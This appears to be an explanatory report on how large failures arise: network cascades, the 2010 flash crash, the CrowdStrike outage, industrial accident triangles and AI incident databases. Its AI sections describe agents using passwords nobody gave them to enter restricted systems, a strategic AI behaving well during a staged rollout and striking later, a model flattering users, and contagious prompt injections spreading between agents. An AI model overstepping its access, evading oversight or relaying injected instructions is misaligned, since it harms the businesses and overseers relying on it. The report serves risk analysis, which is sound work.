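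Dobson and colleagues report that Stubna and Fowler applied this version to North American blackouts, treating limited engineering resources as the firebreaks. It gives a tail exponent of exactly 1, close to the observed values, and it fitted the data even better once they allowed for engineers putting some resources in the wrong places. We therefore can't tell from the severity data which explanation is right. Carlson and Doyle warn against treating a power law by itself as a sign of a critical point.

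The two explanations have different implications for extrapolation. The distribution of avalanches in a sandpile depends little on where the grains land, but the distribution of fires in a well-designed forest depends heavily on whether sparks keep landing where the forester expected. Carlson and Doyle found that in a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones if the sparks land evenly instead. One missing section of firebreak can also let a fire into the next stand. Even a long record of fires that followed a perfect power law would be little help in predicting what happens after either change.

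Designers can also choose a thinner tail. The forester in this model treats one fire that burns 1,000 trees as no worse than 1,000 fires that burn one tree each. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* shows that if the forester gives extra weight to large losses, the power law disappears and disastrous fires become much rarer. The average yield also falls, because the original plan already maximized it.

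### Two networks that need each other

The gap between small failures and total collapse can come from the way networks depend on each other, as well as from a high load. Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this dependence with two random networks of equal size, in which every node depends on one partner in the other network.

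1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners in the second network fail with them.
2. The failures break the first network into pieces. Only nodes connected to its largest piece keep working.
3. The partners of the nodes that were cut off fail too, which breaks up the second network further.
4. Nodes cut off there bring down their partners in the first network, and this repeats until no more nodes fail.

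A single random network shrinks smoothly as more of its nodes fail. If each node has four links on average, the largest piece vanishes only when 75% of the nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks of the same kind collapse much sooner and all at once. The table gives the share of nodes that still work at the end, calculated from the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues for very large networks.

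| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

An initial failure just below the threshold of 38.6% leaves about 31% of the nodes working, while one just above it leaves none. No initial failure leaves a share between those two, so the final damage would have a gap even if initial failures came in every size.

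A few highly connected nodes make a single network more robust against random failures, which will probably miss them, but they make two interdependent networks less robust. A well-connected node may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and it fails when that node is cut off. An engineer who tested each network separately could therefore choose the design that is more fragile when the two are joined.

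The model makes collapse easier than it is in reality. Every node depends completely on its partner, whereas a real control centre may have batteries, and a power station can often run for a while without outside instructions. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites later work by Parshani and Buldyrev, which found that weakening the dependence enough makes the collapse gradual again. Whether two real networks would collapse suddenly therefore depends on how many of their parts can work without the other network. Small failures would provide little evidence about this, because after an initial failure of 10%, the interdependent networks in the table are only three percentage points worse off than the single one.

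## Failures in automated trading and shared software

Automated trading can fail in a cascade, much as a power grid does when lines overload, with one program's trades triggering trades by others. This happened in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded within 36 minutes. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail because they share a defect. A faulty update from the security company crashed millions of computers at almost the same time, but no computer passed the fault to another. AI agents could fail together in either way, and the shape of the tail depends on which it is.

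### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes its main findings. A mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

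1. At 2:32 p.m. the fund started an automated selling program. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
3. Buyers became scarce. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The program had sold about 35,000.
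4. The exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in those 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The fall was fastest at the end. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, described a drop of 12.75 index points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

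The program's selling rule could create a feedback loop. High-frequency traders resold contracts quickly, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. Suppose each contract it sold led to m trades in the next minute, including its own sale. Since the program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, each trade would cause 0.09m further trades on average, a number called the branching ratio. If m is 5, the ratio is 0.45 and volume settles at 1.8 times its normal level. If m is 10, the ratio is 0.9 and volume settles at ten times normal. If m is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The loop alone would explain that if m were about 9.7, but many other people were also trading heavily.

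Using records that identified the account behind every trade, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often bought or sold the last 100 contracts at a given price just before the price moved, so slower traders got a worse price. In a calm market this only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds, but when most people are selling, it makes prices fall faster.

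The trigger of the crash is disputed. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012), the data company Nanex found that the fund's program waited for buyers to come to it and did most of its selling after prices had hit bottom. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds. The official figures are consistent with Nanex's timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 with using "spoofing" algorithms shortly before the crash. These algorithms place orders that the trader plans to cancel.

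The program sold the rest of its contracts while prices were rising, so the pause did not work by stopping the seller. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. But the pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

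### Crashes too fast for people

A single crash is not evidence of how often smaller ones happen. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched stock data from 2006 to early 2011 for very short price moves. They counted an event if a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day. In one, a share lost 14% of its value in 25 milliseconds. A journal published the work in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

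Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of crashes and upward spikes lasting longer than a second fitted a power law well, with p-values near 1. As they included shorter events, the fit broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people cannot intervene on shorter timescales, and that a market consisting only of machines behaves differently.

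Their explanation is crowding. In their model, traders watch recent prices and each uses whichever of its strategies has done best lately. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders act alike and their orders mostly cancel out. The typical price swing then grows with the square root of the number of traders, from about 32 units for 1,000 traders to 100 for 10,000. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they have fewer strategies to choose from. If there are only 16, many traders make the same move at once, and the typical swing grows in proportion to their number, from at least 144 units for 1,000 traders to at least 1,440 for 10,000. With this crowding, price changes of some sizes hardly occur, which would explain why the power law fails.

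This evidence for a change of regime is weaker than it looks. About ten times as many events lasted 100–200 milliseconds as lasted 900–1,000, so the power law passed the test where there were the fewest events and it was hardest to reject. Some of the breakdown could reflect the larger sample, although Johnson and colleagues say that other statistical measures show the same change.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010, and traced 68% to a more mundane cause, a type of order called an intermarket sweep. Such an order executes immediately on one exchange, even if another exchange has better prices. US rules required the trader to respect only the best price on each of the other exchanges, so a large order could use up all the nearby offers on one exchange while plenty remained elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell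 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and then recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades in that fall were marked as sweeps.

If one trader's order caused such an event, the event was not a cascade, and its size depended on the size of the order and the number of offers it met. Johnson and colleagues had argued against regulation as the cause because rises were as common as falls, but a sweep can push prices either way. However, the labels do not identify the trader, so several programs could have sent sweeps at once. Golub and colleagues also could not classify 28% of the events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, still describes their causes as controversial.

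The shape of the distribution also depends on how researchers define an event. Both groups counted only events shorter than 1.5 seconds, which excluded anything like the flash crash. Sornette argues in *Mastering Uncertainty* that analysts should measure each unbroken run of losses as one event, and that the largest market falls then stand apart as dragon kings. Three successive daily falls of 5% would appear as three fairly ordinary entries in a list of daily changes, but as a single loss of 14% in a list of runs.

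### One defect in 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty one. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and the fault affected only Windows computers that were online and received the file in that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online after ten days.

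The defect, described in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), was a tiny mismatch. The file format had 21 fields, but the software on each computer supplied only 20 values. Four earlier files caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a value there. The July file required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

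The company had several layers of testing, but they all missed the same defect. Its tests accepted anything in the 21st field, and the program that checked new files wrongly assumed that the software would supply 21 values. Four successful updates were therefore almost no evidence that the fifth was safe. There was also no series of gradually larger failures to extrapolate from, because the defect had no effect until it crashed every computer that loaded the file.

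A shared defect can produce a very different tail from independent failures with the same average. Suppose 1,000 computers each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and 30 almost never fail on the same day. If one shared defect causes all the failures, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases. A cascade can stop after any number of failures, whereas a shared defect that always causes a crash affects about as many machines as are running identical copies of the software.

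Even so, a record of many shared defects could look like a record of cascades. If the number of software products with at least x users is proportional to 1/x, and every product is equally likely to get a faulty update, then outage sizes follow a power law with a = 1, up to the number of users of the most popular product. This distribution reflects market share and would change if customers all moved to one supplier. Counting installed copies would therefore be a better way to estimate the largest possible outage than extrapolating from past outages.

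The number of machines that fail is also a poor measure of harm. Microsoft attributed the broad economic and social effects of the outage to the kind of businesses that use CrowdStrike. A shared defect can start a cascade if other systems depend on the failed machines.

### How AI agents could fail together

A large common-cause failure of AI agents is possible because most agents depend on a few companies. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. A defect or outage at any of these companies could affect agents at thousands of otherwise unconnected businesses.

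Trout and colleagues mention other weaknesses that companies share, including attacks that work on every model, poisoned training data, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software tools. They also include court rulings, since a single decision can make many companies liable at once. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

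A shared flaw in an AI model may not affect every copy at once, because many flaws appear only in certain situations. If a million copies of a model each meet the triggering situation once in 10,000 hours of use, about 100 fail each hour. About 130 would fail in total if the developer withdrew the model as quickly as CrowdStrike withdrew its file, and about 16,800 if the withdrawal took a week. A week is realistic for a flaw that is harder to notice than a crash. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that the model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions.

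Agents can also pass failures to one another. A prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction, and a contagious one makes the agent send the same text on. If each affected agent contacts 20 others and 10% of them obey, each passes the instruction to two more on average (a branching ratio of 2), and it can spread through most of the network. If only a third of the agents use a vulnerable model, the ratio falls to 0.67 and an outbreak reaches three agents on average. Relying on a few models therefore raises the risk of cascades as well as common-cause failures. Trout and colleagues say that researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks, and that none has persisted or caused a major loss.

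Mistakes can spread without an attacker. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, the same scam targeted two agents. Each correctly judged it to be fake, but they took their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. They were right this time, but agents that treat agreement as evidence could confirm each other's errors just as easily. Estimating a branching ratio would require more than two agents and a count of how many others each mistaken agent misleads.

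A feedback loop has also occurred in public use. In 2023 people got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues compare such loops to flash crashes and bank runs. They estimate that at most fifty people in the world work full-time on failures among groups of agents.

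### What halts, diversity and isolation do to the tail

Trout and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate whole populations of agents when they behave abnormally, as exchanges do with trading. Such a halt limits how large a cascade can grow, but the limit depends on the delay. If a harmful instruction reaches twice as many agents every minute and an alarm sounds at 1,000, a halt one minute later stops it at 2,000, and a halt ten minutes later at about a million. The halt also has to cover every connected system, as the trades in individual shares showed in 2010.

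A halt cannot help if every copy of the software fails at once, so the equivalent protection is a staged rollout. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software this way, but it began doing so for these smaller files only after the outage. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had waited long enough to notice the crashes before sending it to more, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

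Diversity makes large failures rarer but can make small ones more common. The table compares two hypothetical cases, one in which a million agents all run on one model and one in which they are split equally among three. Each model has a 1% chance per year of a defect that disables every agent using it.

| Arrangement | Chance of any outage in a year | Agents hit in a typical outage | Chance in a year that all fail |
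|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Three models with unrelated defects | 3% | 333,000 | 1 in a million |
| Three models, with a tenth of each one's risk coming from a defect common to all | 2.8% | 333,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three models with unrelated defects, where one outage overloads the other two | 3% | 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 |

The last row shows what could happen if backups lack spare capacity. Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider, so one outage does not stop their product. But if three equal providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would each need 105% of their capacity to serve everyone. Backups then turn a common-cause failure into a cascade, and a total outage is three times as likely as with a single model. If the providers each run at 60%, the remaining two need only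 90% each, and the backups work.

Having different systems helps only if they behave differently in the same situation. In Johnson and colleagues' model, adding traders with random strategies shrinks extreme price moves by a factor of at most 1.4, while adding traders who tend to do the opposite of the crowd shrinks them about tenfold. Using three AI models would provide little protection against a malicious instruction that all three follow.

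Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. Trout and colleagues suggest "agent firewalls" that block malicious instructions from passing between organizations. If these worked perfectly, no cascade could be larger than the largest organization's group of agents, but the firewalls would not protect against a defect that every model already has.

### Agents that choose when to act

Neither the selling program nor the CrowdStrike file could time its actions to do the most damage. The program sold 9% of the volume regardless of price, and the file crashed each computer the next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification. How often such failures happen depends partly on chance, because a shock has to arrive when the system is fragile. At 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a sale of 1,100 contracts was larger than all the remaining buy orders, but the same sale that morning would have used up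 only about 1% of the buy orders. If a market is that fragile for one trading minute a year, an order that arrives at a random time during trading has about one chance in 98,000 of landing in that minute. An AI trader that could recognize when the market was fragile and wait until then to place its order would not depend on that chance.

A strategic AI could also defeat a staged rollout by behaving well in the first group and acting only once the rollout was complete. CrowdStrike's file would have crashed the first computers that received it, so testing it on a small group would have exposed the defect. Copies of a strategic AI could act together without communicating if they all waited for the same public event.

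## Whether minor injuries predict industrial disasters

For decades, safety managers in factories, mines and refineries have assumed that small accidents foreshadow serious ones. The assumption goes back to the 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 injure nobody. The accident triangle shows these numbers with the major injury at the top. Many companies took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones too.

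### Where the triangle came from

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) puts the number of incidents Heinrich analysed at about 50,000. Nobody can now check how he collected or classified them. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for the original research. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. The ratio's figure of 300 no-injury accidents is the hardest to trust, because such accidents are rarely recorded.

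In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. He added a category for accidents that only damage property, and arrived at 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and ten minor injuries for each serious injury. His sample was far larger than Heinrich's, but the near-miss figure came from interviews with workers, not from the reports. Heinrich had found 29 minor injuries for each serious one. The two men defined their categories differently, so both ratios could be right for their own data, but neither ratio is universal.

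The shape also depends on what companies have to report. The US mining data that Yorio and Moore used include about 149 injuries with lost or restricted workdays for every year in which a mine had a death, but only 33 events without an injury. Harmless events are surely more common than that, but mines only have to report certain kinds, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

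The triangle's levels are ordinal, meaning they rank accidents by severity without specifying how much worse one level is than the next. The triangle therefore has no tail exponent, and nobody can use it to extrapolate from an accident that badly injures one worker to an explosion that kills fifteen.

### Correlation and shared cause

Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, separates the triangle's descriptive claim from its predictive one. The descriptive claim is that minor injuries are more common than serious ones, which hardly anyone disputes. The predictive claim is that a 20% cut in minor injuries will bring a 20% cut in serious ones, which requires both to have the same causes. An intermediate claim is that sites with more minor accidents also have more serious ones. People often treat this correlation as proof of a shared cause.

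Suppose a site has 100 injuries a year. Eighty are sprains and slips, of which one in 10,000 is fatal, and 20 come from moving vehicles and falls from height, of which one in 100 is fatal. The expected number of deaths is 0.208 a year. If managers halve the sprains and slips, total injuries drop by 40% and expected deaths by 2%. If they halve the other group instead, total injuries drop by only 10%, but expected deaths drop by 48%. A site with twice as many workers would have twice as many injuries and deaths, so minor injuries and deaths would correlate strongly across sites, but the correlation would be useless as a guide to preventing deaths.

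### What the mine records show

Yorio and Moore used data from 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

Mines averaged 5.5 injuries with lost or restricted days in the year before a year with a fatal accident, compared with 0.5 at other times. But big mines have more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked shrinks the difference from about tenfold to about twofold. For reportable events without an injury, the same adjustment shrinks it from about fifteenfold to about sevenfold.

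The table gives the main results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means each extra incident raises the odds of a death the following year by 10%. The last column gives the ratios adjusted for hours worked and the other types of incident, with 95% intervals.

| Type of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
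| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

After adjustment, disabling injuries and events that hurt nobody still have a clear effect, but the two kinds of ordinary injury, which make up 86% of the incidents, do not. An odds ratio of 1.02 applies to each event, so 35 extra events would double the odds.

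Harmless events may predict deaths better than actual injuries do because about 75% of the harmless events were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Such a fall can easily kill anyone standing underneath, whereas an injury like a sprained back has little potential to be fatal. Yorio and Moore offer this explanation as speculation, since they did not compare the causes of the incidents.

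The researchers found something closer to a triangle when they sorted mines by the total number of workdays lost or restricted. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with 1–16 such days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none, but the odds ratio was 1.75 for mines with 17–100 days and 2.69 for those with more than 100. The researchers chose these bands after trying several, which probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

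*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up with data from the same regulator, also found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there the following year. But Krause, in ISHN's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities*, cites a 2007 RAND study that apparently found no relationship between US injury rates and deaths.

Yorio and Moore conclude that mines should expect fewer deaths if they reduce lesser incidents, though by an unknown proportion. Their data cannot establish that, because nobody intervened to reduce those incidents. A badly run mine may have both loose roofs and careless record-keeping, and fixing one would not fix the other. The study also provides little evidence about disasters, because it treats a year with one death the same as a year with many. For example, 2010 counts as a single fatal year for the Upper Big Branch mine, where an explosion killed 29 miners.

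### Whether serious injuries have different causes

Heinrich had reason to expect minor and serious injuries to share causes because he blamed 88% of accidents on workers' unsafe acts. If the same careless habit causes hundreds of harmless slips and eventually a broken skull, correcting it prevents them all. Manuele rejects this view, having concluded from a review of more than 1,700 investigation reports that most problems lie in how management designs and runs the work.

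If minor and serious injuries had the same causes, their rates should fall together. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that over 15 years the US rate of non-fatal recordable injuries fell by 51%, while the death rate fell by 25.5%. The safety professionals' association ASSP reports that non-fatal injuries fell by 68.5% from 1992 to 2019, yet the 5,333 deaths in 2019 were the most since 2007. National trends are weak evidence about causes, though. A company can hide a sprain much more easily than a death, so some of the fall in minor injuries may be due to less reporting.

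Incident descriptions give a more direct test. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* examined 1,028 cases from seven multinational companies to judge whether each situation, if repeated, could reasonably kill someone or cause a life-altering injury. About 21% of cases had this potential. The other 79%, such as back strains, were unlikely to have been much worse. Among injuries that had not been serious, the share with this potential ranged from 10% to 36% between companies.

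The researchers then compared the causes of 55 incidents that were, or could have been, serious with the causes of 35 that could not have been.

| Cause | Serious or potentially serious | No serious potential |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in life-saving rules, such as those for work at height | 42% | 0% |
| A routine task changed and nobody recognized the new danger | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

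These differences are large, but the method partly produces them. The researchers judged an incident's potential severity from its circumstances, then used much the same circumstances to classify its cause. If a fall from a scaffold counts as potentially serious because of the height, then potentially serious incidents will often involve failures in the rules for working at height. The method is still useful for deciding which minor incidents to worry about, but it provides weaker independent evidence that the causes differ.

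Other research is divided on whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite work by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found distinct causes for accidents of different severity, and work on British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf that found consistent causes across severities. Both could be right, because the causes may be the same within one kind of accident but differ between kinds. A train that passes a red signal may stop in time or hit another train, and the cause is the same either way, but a passenger who trips on a platform does so for different reasons.

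The seven-company study excluded explosions and fires that killed several people, on the grounds that they might bias the findings. So even this evidence concerns accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

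1. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out.
2. A faulty gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.
3. The tower overflowed, and the rising pressure opened its relief valves. These sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air, an outdated design with no flare to burn off what escaped.
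4. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Shortly before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, contract workers had come back from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In July 2004 the refinery had reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Senior executives had considered intervening at the refinery but held off because the injury rate was improving. Three people died there in 2004, but BP's formula counted each death as one recordable injury, like any other, so deaths barely affected the rate.

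BP set up a panel under former US secretary of state James Baker to review safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker. Process safety is about leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other conditions that can lead to explosions and toxic releases. The panel found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, and had wrongly taken improving rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. BP was not the only company to do this.

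An injury rate can hardly reflect the risk of an explosion. Suppose the annual chance of an explosion that injures 180 people rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The higher risk adds no injuries until an explosion happens, and a campaign about seat belts and handrails could lower the injury rate in the meantime.

Incidents other than injuries had given plenty of warning. In the years before the disaster, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. BP had no record of three of them in its databases, listed the other five as environmental releases, and investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and had stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Across the refinery, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399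 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the injury rate fell.

Texas City shows that a refinery can have a low injury rate and still have a high risk of an explosion. It does not show that a low injury rate is a bad sign, because investigators study Texas City because it exploded, and refineries with few injuries and no explosion are not investigated in the same detail. Deepwater Horizon is a second example. On the day the rig exploded in 2010, company officials were aboard to praise its crew for having no lost-time injuries, according to Insurance Journal.

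### Sorting incidents before counting them

Minor events help predict a major one when they complete some of the steps that lead to it. Analysts should therefore sort incidents by mechanism before counting them, as the nuclear precursor programme does, and include incidents that hurt nobody.

A triangle for explosions like the one at Texas City would include overfilled towers but not sprained ankles. It would also rank incidents differently. If a tower overfilled during start-up but nobody was hurt, the incident would belong fairly near the top of this triangle, but at the bottom of an injury triangle.

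Injury counts stop being a good measure of how well managers run the rest of a site once managers work hard to reduce them. This weakens the best argument for keeping a single triangle, which is that all accidents at a site may share a deeper cause. Managers who neglect maintenance may also neglect training, so a site with many sprains could also have many leaks. Texas City did have causes like this, including budget cuts, tired operators and poor upkeep. But managers there paid close attention to personal injuries, partly because their bonuses depended on them. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

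Sorting also has drawbacks. Eight releases are far fewer than a refinery's injuries, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance. Sorting can miss a path to disaster nobody has thought of, as an event tree can, so setting unexplained incidents aside for study would be safer than discarding them. In the seven-company study, the researchers judged that interviews or observation could have revealed the warning signs in 87% of 55 serious or potentially serious cases, but they already knew what they were looking for.

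The same problem would arise with AI incidents. A hypothetical company runs a customer-service chatbot and a software agent. In January the chatbot makes 10,000 factual errors, one of which costs a customer money. The agent tries 40 times to use passwords that nobody gave it, and gets into a restricted system four times without doing any damage. (Some companies disclosed real unauthorized actions by their agents in 2026.) By June the company has halved the chatbot's errors to 5,000, but the agent now makes 80 attempts and gets in eight times. The total number of incidents has fallen by 49%, and only the chatbot has caused a measurable loss.

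These incidents belong in two triangles. The disaster at the top of the first might be a person's death caused by a wrong answer to their question about a medicine, while the second might end with an agent getting into a power company's control system and shutting it down. Better factual accuracy would make the first disaster less likely but would probably do little about the second. Whether the second has become more likely depends on the number of runs as well as the number of attempts, since 80 attempts would be an improvement if there were four times as many runs.

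The triangles separate incidents by mechanism rather than by product. If the agent misreads a document and wrongly concludes that it has permission to use a password, that factual error is a step towards unauthorized access and belongs in the second triangle.

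## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents are a natural source for estimating the severity distribution because they cover many kinds of system and go back about a decade. But most of their contents come from news reports, and they mostly record severity as a rank instead of a number of deaths or dollars lost.

### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and experts, and its editors review each one. It includes alleged harms as well as established ones. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a later figure of 1,600 incidents.

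The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents and also covers hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 incidents but excluded the OECD monitor because it lacks manual review and defines an incident more broadly. The monitor's counts are therefore not comparable with the study's.

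The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to grade them. According to Mylius (2025) in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarizes the reports and lists the harms. In a separate request, it then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong grades. The tracker began with ten types of harm and now has 13, each with its own grade, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*.

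MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, set out criteria for the five levels when it asked experts to forecast AI harms. The table gives these criteria for three of the original ten types.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
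| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

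The levels are unevenly spaced. A crash that kills 150 people gets the same physical grade as an attack that kills 500,000. The financial scale also has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. The CrowdStrike outage may fall in that gap, since Trout and colleagues estimate that it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

"Catastrophic" on this scale also differs from OpenAI's threshold for catastrophe, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would pass that threshold but reach only level 4 on this scale. The two definitions are much closer for financial damage.

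### What the grades look like

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and ten were at level 5. Both numbers are misleading, although they look like a heavy tail, with many small losses and a few enormous ones.

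Level 1 includes incidents with no financial harm, so many of the 1,166 probably involved other problems, such as biased decisions or offensive images. The count is therefore a poor measure of how common small financial losses are.

The ten at level 5 are harder to believe. If the tracker uses the cut-offs in the table, each caused a direct loss of at least $100 billion, more than the CrowdStrike outage did. Misgrading is a likelier explanation. When Mylius spot-checked an early version of the tool, about 20% of incidents had a grade one or two points away from a human's. There were 322 incidents with a financial grade other than 1 or 5, and wrongly raising 3% of those to level 5 would account for all ten. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the tool could do well on average and still get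 most of the level 5 grades wrong, because there are so few of them.

Giudici and colleagues also used versions of the Gini index of inequality to measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. Environmental harm scored highest, and they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. It scored highest because nearly every incident is at the same level. Only one incident had a direct environmental grade above 1, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater severity.

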